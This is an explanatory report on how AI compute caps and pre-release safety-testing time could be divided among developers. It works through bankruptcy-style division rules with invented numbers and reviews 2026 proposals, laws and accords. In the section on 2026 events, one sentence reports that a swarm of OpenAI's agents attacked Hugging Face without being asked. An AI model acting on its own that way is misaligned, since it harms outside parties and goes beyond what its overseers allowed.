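# Dividing compute quotas and safety-testing access among AI developers: allocation rules, enforcement and compliance

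## What would AI developers have to share, and why is a rule needed?

A compute quota limits how much computing power (compute) one AI developer may use over a set period. Developers are companies or institutions, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that train advanced AI models, and they use compute to train, run and experiment on those models. Quotas become necessary once developers accept, or a government imposes, a cap on their combined compute use. If developers plan to use ten million chips between them and the cap allows six million, each can support the cap and still expect the others to make the cuts. Someone has to divide the total into shares, and the rule for doing so determines which developers slow down most.

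Safety testing raises a related problem because outside specialists evaluate many new models before release, and there are few of these specialists. Once a release has to wait for their verdict, developers will care a great deal about whose model the specialists test first.

### What compute is and how to count it

In training, large numbers of chips work for weeks or months to produce a model, adjusting its internal values until its outputs improve. Inference is running a model, for example to answer a customer's question. Researchers also run experiments to try out new algorithms and data. Most of these experiments are far smaller than a full training run.

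The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. But chips differ a lot in speed, so counting chip-hours alone would favour whoever owns the newest chips. The usual fix is to convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) with the same performance. For example, if a newer chip hypothetically did the work of 2.5 H100s, a thousand of them would count as 2,500 H100-equivalents, and running them for a day would use 60,000 H100-equivalent hours. The ratio is open to dispute because one chip may be faster than another at training but slower at inference. A developer under a quota would have good reason to argue for a ratio that understates its own chips' performance.

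Only some of this compute goes to capabilities R&D, the work of making models more capable, which is what proposals to limit compute usually target. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, counts as capabilities R&D the training of more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, and any in-house inference for these purposes. It also counts work that helps both safety and capabilities. In the paper's made-up example of a developer's accounts, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D and another 2% to customer traffic that the developer later trains on. Serving customers takes 19%, monitoring for misuse 4%, and research with little effect on capabilities 4%. The remaining 7% sits idle.

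So a quota on capabilities R&D can't rely on the distinction between training and inference. An AI coding agent that helps a company's own researchers build the next model is doing inference, but that work belongs under capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think this is tolerable as long as developers can't use the leftover categories to advance capabilities much.

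### Three resources, scarce for different reasons

The compute that developers already own or rent is the most contentious thing to divide. A developer that uses its own data centre takes nothing physical away from the others. A quota deliberately creates scarcity by limiting how much computing developers are allowed to do, even on equipment they have already paid for. It has to count rented chips too, or a developer could escape it by renting from a cloud company.

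Time on public or pooled computers is scarce in a more ordinary way, since an hour granted to one applicant is unavailable to the others. Governments, universities and consortia pay for these machines and grant hours on them to applicants. A company with large data centres of its own doesn't need these grants, but a university group or a small company may be unable to train a sizeable model without one. Developers would probably bargain much harder over quotas than over grants, even where the arithmetic is the same, because a quota takes away from what they have while a grant adds to it.

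Pre-deployment testing, meaning safety evaluation of a model by an outside body before release, is a service that can be measured in evaluator-weeks, each being one week of work by one evaluation team. If a team needs four weeks per model, it can test thirteen models a year. If developers want to release twenty that year and testing is optional, seven are released untested and no developer has to wait. If release depends on the test, those seven have to wait, and testing capacity limits developers even though nobody set out to ration it.

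Because of this difference, the sensible response to a shortage of evaluators is to train and pay more of them, whereas raising a compute cap because developers find it tight would defeat its purpose. An unused evaluator-week is wasted, but unused compute quota only leaves total use a little below the cap. A developer waiting for a testing slot can also carry on with research for its next model, so a queue may delay releases without slowing capabilities R&D much. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) raises a similar worry about rules that only delay training runs, since better algorithms pile up unused in the meantime and progress may come in a burst when the runs go ahead.

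### How the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). It eventually had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to pace automated AI research across the whole field, but they did not propose a cap or shares. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories argued that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools exist for slowing down together.

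Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He committed Anthropic, on its own, to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access to a developer's internal systems and staff. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and beyond that to agreement between governments. He added that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Dividing a cap is probably one of them, since agreements among competitors about how much each will produce or use are generally suspect under antitrust law.

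In November people began to propose actual limits. On 10 November Lifland argued for verified compute disclosure, in which developers report how they used their compute and an independent auditor checks their reports. About a week later Larsen and Dean added a uniform share cap, under which every developer could use at most the same percentage of its own compute for capabilities R&D; their main estimate uses 15%. On 22 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not give a level or a starting date.

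On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers not to cap compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his preferred alternative as blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

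Pachocki and Amodei, two of the most senior people in the industry to back limits, have both proposed limits on what models can do. A capability threshold leaves no total to divide among developers, because they all face the same line. The scarce resource is then the time of the testers who determine which side of the line a model falls on, so a policy that avoids dividing compute can make dividing testing time more pressing. The threshold also does not stop every developer at once. Lifland points out that conditional pacing, which applies only when a risk assessment or capability test triggers it, can slow one company while another carries on. He also argues that nearly every such rule needs compute accounting anyway, since a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

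Compute quotas therefore have serious advocates but are still some way from consensus. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* on 18 November that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. The proposals since then have done little to settle either question.

### What is in force in December 2026

No frontier developer is known to be under a binding compute quota, although binding laws on frontier AI do exist. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's AI Act places evaluation and reporting duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The amount of compute used in training helps determine which developers each law covers, but neither law limits how much compute those developers may use.

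Testing is closer to being a real constraint. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a Senate bill called the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, the United States already has something like approval before release, without a licensing statute.

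The main voluntary commitment is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its content as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates for some of it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor in place by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a review of compliance by a board committee, which the companies "will aim" to hold by that same January date. Several of the largest AI companies now want auditors by the same day, an early, small-scale example of competition for testing capacity. Anthropic has also voluntarily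 delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Everything else is a proposal, including the uniform share cap, Pachocki's common limits, Amodei's thresholds and the bills in Congress. Those bills include MONITOR, the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues find that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation regime, and the government could block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligent AI.

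The prospects for a strong federal law are uncertain. Wiblin thinks in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so an override would need at least eleven Republican senators. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may well act first.

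This account is based on public statements, published proposals and press reports. These are good evidence of what people have asked for and promised, but they cannot show how a developer would behave under a quota.

### Fairness and compliance

Suppose a cap came into force and a small developer received 5% of it. Its managers might complain that 5% is too little, given what they need or what a rival got. This complaint is about distributive fairness, which is whether people see the shares themselves as fair. Or the managers might accept the 5% but object that the four largest developers wrote the formula in private, or that auditors check small companies' records more strictly than large ones'. These objections are about procedural fairness, which is whether people see how the shares are decided and enforced as fair.

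Fair procedures and fair shares don't always go together. A lottery for testing slots treats every applicant alike but may give the slot to the developer with the least use for it, while a closed meeting can produce sensible shares. Under a fixed cap, giving one developer a larger share means giving another a smaller one, but adding a hearing or a right of appeal takes compute from nobody. If procedure turned out to matter more than the shares, a fair scheme would be much easier to design.

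A developer that resents its treatment can leave the agreement openly (exit) or break it while remaining a member (non-compliance). It might, for instance, break the agreement by training on rented chips that it leaves out of its reports, or by labelling capabilities research as safety work. Other members see an exit at once and can respond, perhaps by leaving too, but an auditor has to find non-compliance and may miss it. Stricter audits make cheating harder, which could persuade a dissatisfied member to quit instead. Evaluating a measure therefore requires evidence of its effect on exit as well as on cheating.

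A company can leave a voluntary accord more easily than it can escape a law. Leaving an accord would bring some embarrassment and perhaps lose the company some political goodwill, but to escape a law it would have to stop the regulated work or move it to where the law doesn't apply. Anthropic's own measures are less binding than either. According to Diario TI's summary, Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking any agreement.

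No study has measured how AI developers respond to a compute quota, so the evidence on compliance has to come from laboratory experiments, regulated industries and past agreements in which firms or states accepted quotas. The first question for this evidence is which division of compute and testing time is workable, meaning that someone can calculate it, check it and maintain it as developers grow and new ones arrive. The second is whether compliance changes when developers think the division is fair, or whether audits and penalties determine compliance regardless.

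## How much would each developer get under proportional, equal and mixed rules?

Dividing a compute cap has the same mathematical form as dividing a bankrupt company's assets among its creditors. Economists call this a claims problem because several parties have valid claims on something and there isn't enough of it to satisfy them all. Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) dates the formal study of claims problems to O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). Thomson has since written a book-length survey of the field, *How to Divide When There Isn't Enough*.

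E is the cap, and c is a developer's claim, the amount used to calculate its quota. The claims add up to more than E. A division rule uses the cap and the claims to set quotas that add up to E. No quota is negative or larger than the developer's claim.

Three invented developers share a cap of 400 thousand H100-equivalents running for a year. In the same units, Alpha claims 600, Beta 300 and Gamma 100. For now, each claim is assumed to equal the compute the developer used for capabilities R&D in the year before the cap. The arithmetic below is exact, but the arguments about which division is fair come from law, philosophy and mathematics, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

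### Five ways to divide 400

The proportional rule gives every developer the same fraction of its claim:

quota = E × c ÷ (sum of all claims)

The claims add up to 1,000, so the fraction is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. Alpha gets 240, Beta 120 and Gamma 40.

The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, m, except that nobody gets more than its claim:

quota = the smaller of c and m, with m chosen so that the quotas add up to E

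Splitting 400 equally among the three developers gives each 133.3. Gamma claimed only 100, so it gets 100, which leaves 300 for Alpha and Beta, or 150 each. Both claimed more than that, so m is 150 and the quotas are 150, 150 and 100.

The equal-losses rule equalises the cuts. Everyone loses the same amount, k, except that nobody loses more than its whole claim:

quota = c − k, or zero if that is negative, with k chosen so that the quotas add up to E

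The developers must give up 600 in total, or 200 each. Gamma has only 100 to give up, so its quota falls to zero. Alpha and Beta split the other 500 equally, so each loses 250. This leaves Alpha with a quota of 350, Beta with 50 and Gamma with 0.

The Talmud rule is a hybrid of equal awards and equal losses. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, reconstructed it from three worked cases in the Babylonian Talmud that had puzzled scholars for about two thousand years. It works on half-claims:

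- If E is at most half the sum of the claims, halve every claim and apply the equal-awards rule to the halves.
- If E is larger, give everyone half its claim, then divide the rest by applying the equal-losses rule to the other halves.

The cap of 400 is less than half the total claims of 1,000, so equal awards applies, and no developer can receive more than half its claim. These limits are 300 for Alpha, 150 for Beta and 50 for Gamma. An equal split would give each developer 133.3, but Gamma's limit is 50. Splitting the remaining 350 equally would give Alpha and Beta 175 each, but Beta's limit is 150. This leaves 200 for Alpha, so the quotas are 200, 150 and 50.

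Finally, negotiators can guarantee everyone a floor and divide the rest proportionally. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, study a family of such rules. With a floor of L, each developer first gets L (or its whole claim, if that is smaller). What remains of the cap then goes out in proportion to what each developer still lacks:

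quota = floor + (E − sum of floors) × (c − floor) ÷ (sum of all claims − sum of floors)

When L is 50, the floors use 150 and leave 250. The unmet claims are 550, 250 and 50, or 850 in total, so each developer gets 250 ÷ 850 (about 29.4%) of its unmet claim. That adds 161.8 for Alpha, 73.5 for Beta and 14.7 for Gamma. With the floor included, the quotas are 211.8 for Alpha, 123.5 for Beta and 64.7 for Gamma.

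A floor of zero gives the same quotas as the proportional rule, and a floor of 150 gives the same quotas as equal awards. Floors between these values compromise between the two rules. For example, a floor of 100 gives quotas of 171.4, 128.6 and 100.

The table sets these results beside the quotas under a looser cap of 800, with the same claims.

| Rule | Alpha, Beta, Gamma at a cap of 400 | Alpha, Beta, Gamma at a cap of 800 |
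| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 240, 120, 40 | 480, 240, 80 |
| Equal awards | 150, 150, 100 | 400, 300, 100 |
| Equal losses | 350, 50, 0 | 533.3, 233.3, 33.3 |
| Talmud | 200, 150, 50 | 525, 225, 50 |
| Floor of 50, rest proportional | 211.8, 123.5, 64.7 | 470.6, 241.2, 88.2 |

At a cap of 400, Alpha does best under equal losses and Gamma under equal awards. Beta gets 150 under equal awards or the Talmud rule. If each developer had one vote, Beta and Gamma would choose equal awards over proportional quotas. If votes were proportional to compute, Alpha would have 60% of them and could impose equal losses. So the developers can't easily choose a rule by voting, because they would first have to agree on how to divide the votes.

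All five rules allow the same total, but the largest single quota ranges from 150 to 350. If the main danger comes from the leading project rather than the combined pace of all projects, that difference could matter more than fairness.

The size of the cap also affects how the rules compare. At a cap of 800, equal awards leaves Beta and Gamma untouched, and Alpha bears the entire cut of 200. Under equal losses, Gamma gets nothing until the cap passes 700. Under the Talmud rule, Gamma's quota is 50 at every cap between 150 and 850, so Gamma has no stake in whether regulators tighten or loosen the cap within that range.

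### Proportional quotas and the existing lead

The proportional rule is the most widely used in practice, according to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026). Its legal rationale, according to Aumann and Maschler, is that each dollar of debt deserves the same treatment, so "one looks at dollars rather than people". For compute, the rule cuts every H100-equivalent of past use by the same 60%, whoever ran it, so Alpha's larger quota reflects its larger past investment.

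The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness consists in satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims should get equal satisfaction and stronger claims more, but weaker claims should still get something. He doesn't intend "proportion" to be taken too precisely. Another philosopher, Curtis, derived the exact proportional rule from the principle that one should satisfy every claim as far as possible while treating each claim equally.

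Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, reject that derivation. Equal awards and equal losses also use up everything available, and one can reasonably say of them, too, that they treat each claim equally. They just equalise different things. To single out the proportional rule, Heilmann and Wintein turn to a theorem proved by Young in 1988, which shows that it is the only rule with all of these properties:

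- It hands out everything available.
- Developers with equal claims get equal quotas.
- The result is the same whether one divides what is available or what is missing.
- The result is the same whether one divides everything at once or in stages.

Heilmann and Wintein accept that the first three requirements have some connection to fairness, but they see hardly any in the requirement about stages. Without that requirement, other rules, including the Talmud rule, also qualify.

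This seems right as philosophy, but the last two properties are useful for a compute cap even if they aren't matters of fairness. One of them concerns dividing the shortfall instead of the available compute. Suppose one negotiator proposes "equal shares", meaning quotas of 150, 150 and 100, while another proposes "equal cuts", meaning 350, 50 and 0. Both are asking for equality, but Alpha's quota is 200 higher under equal cuts. Under the proportional rule, giving each developer 40% of its claim produces the same quotas as cutting each claim by 60%.

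Regulators would also probably revise a cap more than once. Suppose they start at 400 and later raise it to 800, dividing the extra 400 according to the unmet claims. Under the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules, each developer gets the same total as it would from a single division of 800. Under the Talmud rule, Gamma gets 75 from the two divisions but would get 50 from a single one, so it would have a reason to lobby for raising the cap in stages.

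Proportional quotas preserve whatever lead existed when the claims were recorded. Alpha had six times Gamma's compute before the cap and still does after it. That may be fine if Alpha got ahead by careful investment, but if it raced while others held back for safety reasons, the rule rewards the conduct that made a cap necessary.

The same percentage cut may also harm smaller developers more. A developer cut from 600 to 240 can still run a large research programme, though more slowly. One cut from 100 to 40 might have too little compute to train a competitive model. That depends on how much compute a useful project needs, which changes quickly.

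One way to check whether a rule gives small claimants too little is the "reasonable lower bound" that Thomson describes. It guarantees each of n claimants at least one nth of its claim, or one nth of the total available if its claim exceeds that total. With three developers, Gamma should get at least a third of its claim, or 33.3. Its proportional quota of 40 under the cap of 400 meets the bound, but if the cap fell to 200, the quota would be 20, which is too low. Equal losses fails even at 400, because Gamma gets nothing. The Talmud and equal-awards rules always meet the bound.

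### Equal quotas for unequal companies

The case for equal awards is strongest when the cap is very tight. Aumann and Maschler point out that equal division makes good sense when the estate is no larger than the smallest debt, because no creditor can get more than there is. If the cap were 90, any of the three developers could use all of it, so the fact that Alpha used 600 last year and Gamma used 100 would have little bearing on how to divide it.

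A separate argument for equal shares comes from climate policy. It holds that the atmosphere belongs to everyone, so everyone should have an equal share of the right to emit. Bovens (2011) describes this view, which he opposes, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*. A similar argument could be made about compute. If a cap exists because AI development puts the public at risk, then permission to add to that risk looks like a common resource to which nobody starts out with a better claim than anyone else.

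Equal shares of the atmosphere means equal shares per person, so countries with more people would get more. That argument is hard to apply to AI developers because they are companies. Giving a firm of 50 people the same quota as a firm of 5,000 doesn't treat people equally, and a company could ask for a second quota by splitting in two. If the public owns the permission, the argument supports having the government auction it and spend the proceeds on the public at least as much as it supports giving equal quotas to existing companies.

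Equal awards can also ignore large differences in claims. If Alpha had claimed 300 instead of 600, it would still have got 150. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues criticize equal awards more generally for taking too little account of differences in entitlement. Alpha would have to withdraw 75% of its previous compute from capabilities R&D, while Gamma would withdraw none. A government could impose that, but Alpha probably wouldn't volunteer for it.

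These objections seem strong enough to rule out equal awards as a general rule for developers of very different sizes. They are much weaker for developers of similar size, because their equal and proportional quotas are close.

### Equal sacrifice, the halfway point and floors

Under the equal-losses rule, everyone should give up the same amount. Aumann and Maschler report that the medieval jurist Maimonides used equal awards for bankruptcies. But when all the bidders at an auction backed out and the seller had to be compensated, he divided the loss equally among them, except that no bidder paid more than their bid. His choice of rule depended on whether people were receiving money or paying it.

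A compute quota is formally a permission, but since it takes away from what developers already have, Maimonides' distinction might argue for equal losses.

But losing the same number of chips hurts developers with fewer chips more. Giving up 100 chips would cut Alpha's capabilities compute by a sixth and end Gamma's capabilities research. The equal-losses rule also violates Broome's requirement that weaker claims get some satisfaction. It is the hardest of the five rules to defend under a tight cap, and is tolerable only when the cut is small enough that no developer gets close to zero.

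Aumann and Maschler offer several justifications for the Talmud rule. One starts from another Talmudic case, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The person claiming half has conceded the other half, so only one half is in dispute, and they split that equally. The person claiming all of it gets three quarters, and the person claiming half gets one quarter.

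They showed that for any estate, exactly one division satisfies this principle for every pair of claimants. For instance, Alpha and Beta together get 350 under the Talmud rule. Beta claims only 300, so it concedes 50 to Alpha. Alpha claims more than 350 and concedes nothing. They split the disputed 300 equally, which gives Alpha 200 and Beta 150, the same amounts as under the Talmud rule. The same check works for the other two pairs.

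Aumann and Maschler also give a psychological justification. They suggest that people who get more than half of what they are owed think about what they lost, while people who get less than half write off the debt and are glad of whatever they get. On this view, it would be unjust to leave some claimants above half and others below it. Under the Talmud rule, no developer gets more than half its claim when the cap is 400, and none gets less than half when the cap is 800. Proportional quotas also avoid this split. Aumann and Maschler offer the psychology as an interpretation of Talmudic law and didn't test whether people react this way.

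A floor addresses the small developer's problem more directly, and it is easier to explain to a company's board. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues mention that fishery and dairy quota systems often guarantee each producer enough to survive, then divide the rest by capacity or past production. They also suggest using their rules to divide the world's remaining carbon budget among countries. Gimenez-Gomez and colleagues (2016) had already argued for treating that budget as a claims problem, so there is at least a precedent for applying these formulas to a cap meant to limit harm.

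The floor is difficult to choose. A floor of 50 is generous with three developers, but with eight developers who each claim at least 50, the floors alone would use up a cap of 400. A fixed floor also loses value as computing grows. Under the proportional, equal-awards, equal-losses and Talmud rules, doubling every claim and the cap doubles every quota, a property that *Historical claims problems* (2025) defines as scale invariance. With a fixed floor of 50, the same doubling raises Gamma's quota only from 64.7 to 102.7. Setting the floor as a percentage of the cap (12.5% here) fixes this problem.

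With that adjustment, a modest floor plus proportional division looks like the most defensible of the five rules. Shares still mostly reflect past investment, and no small developer is left with nothing. Gamma also gains every time the cap rises, which isn't true under the Talmud rule. But this still assumes that past use is the right basis for a developer's claim.

### What should count as a claim?

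A creditor can document its claim, which is the money it is owed, but no such document exists for compute. A proportional rule is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a basis for developers' claims, such as past use, chips owned, revenue, users or safety record. The uniform share cap, for instance, is a proportional rule in which the claim is each developer's own total compute.

Changing what the claims are based on can reverse the ranking. Suppose Alpha has 100 million users, Beta 300 million and Gamma 600 million. Dividing the 400 in proportion to users gives Alpha 40, Beta 120 and Gamma 240, the exact reverse of the quotas based on past use. If Gamma has chips for only 100 and can't rent more, the spare 140 could go to the other two in proportion to their users, which gives Alpha 75, Beta 225 and Gamma 100 and still leaves Alpha with the least.

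User numbers are probably a poor basis, though. The cap covers compute for capabilities R&D but not for serving customers, so a developer with many users doesn't need a larger quota to keep serving them. Revenue has a similar weakness. Stated need is closer to the purpose of the quota, but developers would have a reason to exaggerate it.

Allocating by past use, known in climate policy as grandfathering, is a more serious option. Knight, in *What is grandfathering?*, observes that it forms a large part of actual emission controls even though political theorists and philosophers routinely dismiss it as unjust. They object that whoever polluted most gets the largest right to pollute.

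Bovens defends grandfathering with ideas from John Locke, who held that people can acquire unowned resources by working on them, so long as they leave enough for others. Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argues that Bovens's defence fails and proposes one based on luck instead. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, treats past use as only one consideration among several, partly because heavy users face higher costs to cut down to any given level.

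Alpha has a better Lockean argument than a polluting country does, because it paid for its chips and nobody paid for the atmosphere. But the cap lets Alpha keep its chips and restricts an activity that may endanger other people. Owning the chips doesn't settle how much of that activity Alpha may carry out, just as owning a furnace doesn't settle how much smoke its owner may release.

Knight's argument about costs applies better here. Alpha has staff, contracts and buildings sized for 600, and an immediate drop to 150 would waste much of that. This justifies giving past use substantial weight in the first years of a cap, but it is a weak reason to keep that weight forever, because Alpha can adjust its plans.

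A safety record works differently, because it isn't an amount of compute. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part II*, provide a way to include it by giving each claim both an amount and a strength. The weighted proportional rule multiplies the two:

quota = E × (strength × amount) ÷ (sum of strength × amount over all developers)

A regulator could still take past use as the amount of each claim, but rate the claims' strength at 1 for Alpha, 2 for Beta and 3 for Gamma because of their safety records. The weighted claims are then 600, 600 and 300, which add up to 1,500. Alpha and Beta each get 160 and Gamma gets 80. Gamma receives 80% of its claim, Beta 53% and Alpha 27%, in proportion to the ratings.

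Weighting can give a developer more than it claimed. With ratings of 1, 2 and 6, all three weighted claims equal 600, so the formula gives each developer 133.3, although Gamma claimed only 100. Wintein and Heilmann therefore prefer a version that limits each developer to its full claim and divides the rest among the others in proportion to their weighted claims. Gamma then gets 100, and Alpha and Beta get 150 each.

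These quotas are the same as the equal-awards quotas, so a developer that lost the argument over which rule to use could get the same result by winning the argument over the safety ratings. If negotiators first agree on "proportional" and leave the claims and weights to a technical committee, the committee will decide most of the division.

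## Which rules for dividing compute have been proposed or used?

Proposals for limiting frontier developers differ in what they base the limit on. Larsen and Dean chose a developer's whole stock of chips. Others would base it on the traffic a developer serves to customers, or make every developer wait the same number of days. No government or group of companies has adopted any of these limits, so the evidence on them consists of arithmetic and argument. Universities and governments do divide time on shared computers, but among researchers rather than rival companies.

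### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Larsen and Dean show what their proposal would change by cutting the capabilities share of their made-up developer's compute from 66% to 20%. Both figures include customer traffic that it later trains on:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
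| Serving customers (other traffic) | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cut frees 46% of the developer's compute. About 70% of that goes to serving customers, and monitoring and the less risky research split the rest. Idle compute doesn't change, because it consists of spare machines, downtime and new equipment that isn't running yet. So the developer doesn't have to switch anything off, and it could earn more than before if it finds enough customers.

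The 20% in this example is milder than the 15% cap in Larsen and Dean's main estimate. They think a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do much of the research on their own successors and each generation arrives faster than the last, by a year. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want it used to put a more durable policy in place.

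Such a deep cut would gain only a year because research speed falls less than proportionally with compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relation holds for R&D compute alone, cutting it from 66% to 15% of the fleet, a factor of 4.4, would make the explosion only about 2.8 times slower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* contains a similar argument about competition between countries: each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so companies that give up a large share of theirs fall behind less than one might expect. This makes a cap easier to accept, but it also means the cap slows progress less.

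### Which developers does a uniform percentage favour?

Under a uniform share cap, a developer's claim is its fleet, meaning all the compute it owns or rents:

quota = permitted percentage × fleet

Suppose developer P has 1,000 units of compute and uses 300 of them for capabilities R&D, while most of the rest serves customers. Developer Q has only 300 units but uses 270 of them for capabilities R&D. A 20% cap gives P a quota of 200 and Q a quota of 60, which add up to 260. The same 260 could also be divided in proportion to past R&D use, or by equal awards:

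| Rule | P's quota | Q's quota | Cut in P's R&D | Cut in Q's R&D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of fleet | 200 | 60 | 33% | 78% |
| Proportional to past R&D use | 137 | 123 | 54% | 54% |
| Equal awards | 130 | 130 | 57% | 52% |

P and Q did almost the same amount of capabilities R&D before the cap, but under the uniform share cap P does more than three times as much as Q. Q's managers could reasonably complain, because the number of customers P serves is not obviously relevant to how much risky research P should be allowed to do.

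If the cap were loosened to 35%, P could raise its R&D from 300 to 350, while Q would have to cut its R&D from 270 to 105.

The rule's main advantage is that it's simple to run. Each developer can calculate its quota from its own records, and nobody has to negotiate a total. A new developer gets a quota without taking compute from the others. The drawback is that the rule sets no fixed total, so if every fleet doubles, the permitted R&D doubles too.

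The rule also needs to define which chips belong to a company's fleet. Suppose P rents out 400 of its 1,000 units to other companies. Its quota is 200 if those units count as P's and 120 if they don't. If both P and its tenants count them, the same chips count toward two quotas. Counting each chip only for the company that decides what runs on it would avoid this.

### What happens to developers that have already slowed down

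Fleet size looks like a better basis for quotas once some developers have held back voluntarily. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and their colleagues set out five criteria for policies that prepare for automated AI research. One is to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries.

Quotas based on past R&D use can easily fail this test. If P had halved its capabilities R&D to 150 out of caution before the regulator recorded the claims, its share of the 260 would fall from 137 to 93, and Q's would rise from 123 to 167. Under the uniform share cap, P would still get 200, because that rule doesn't depend on how P was using its chips.

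Anthropic could run into this problem. It voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a later law based quotas on use during those months, Anthropic would get a smaller quota because it had waited. A regulator could avoid this by choosing a base period before any developer voluntarily slowed down, though that would disadvantage developers that have grown since.

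Fist and colleagues propose incentives rather than a permanent quota, for use if pacing becomes necessary. They would first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, the incentives would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. But another of their criteria is that pacing should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Larsen and Dean's reallocation fits that criterion well because most of the freed compute goes to customers.

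### Equal waiting times

Amodei's speed limit would impose a waiting period rather than divide compute. According to Mynavi News, a developer with a substantially more capable frontier model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait. The purpose is to keep humans involved in AI development and give them time to study each new model.

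The AI Futures Project's best guess in *How to pace the US frontier* is that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic is now trying out a much shorter wait of 14 days after training ends, for models that advance the frontier. During those days, its staff may still use the model for safety and security research if they have found it safe to use internally.

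A waiting period resembles the equal-losses rule, but with days lost instead of chips. It hurts small developers less than an equal loss of chips would, because it can't reduce anyone's quota to zero. But the wait is the same for every model, so developers that finish qualifying models more often lose more time. With a 90-day wait, a developer that finishes one every 180 days can't use its newest model for capabilities research half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a developer that finishes one every 360 days.

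In the meantime, both can keep using their older models and all their chips. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given their research. That loss is small if the new model is slightly better than the old one, but large if it would have tripled the speed of research. This seems like an advantage over a fixed percentage of compute, because the rule restricts developers most when progress is fastest.

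What the rule covers could matter more than how long it makes developers wait. If a law copied the scope of Anthropic's trial, a developer that advances the frontier would have to wait, while one that only catches up might not. Followers would then gain on the leader with every model, whether or not the leader was being careful.

ChinaTalk doesn't count a mandatory delay before public release as pacing, because the developer could still use the new model internally at once.

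### Tradable allowances for serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose limiting inference for customers but not training. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete. They exclude training because they think a cap on all computing for AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research.

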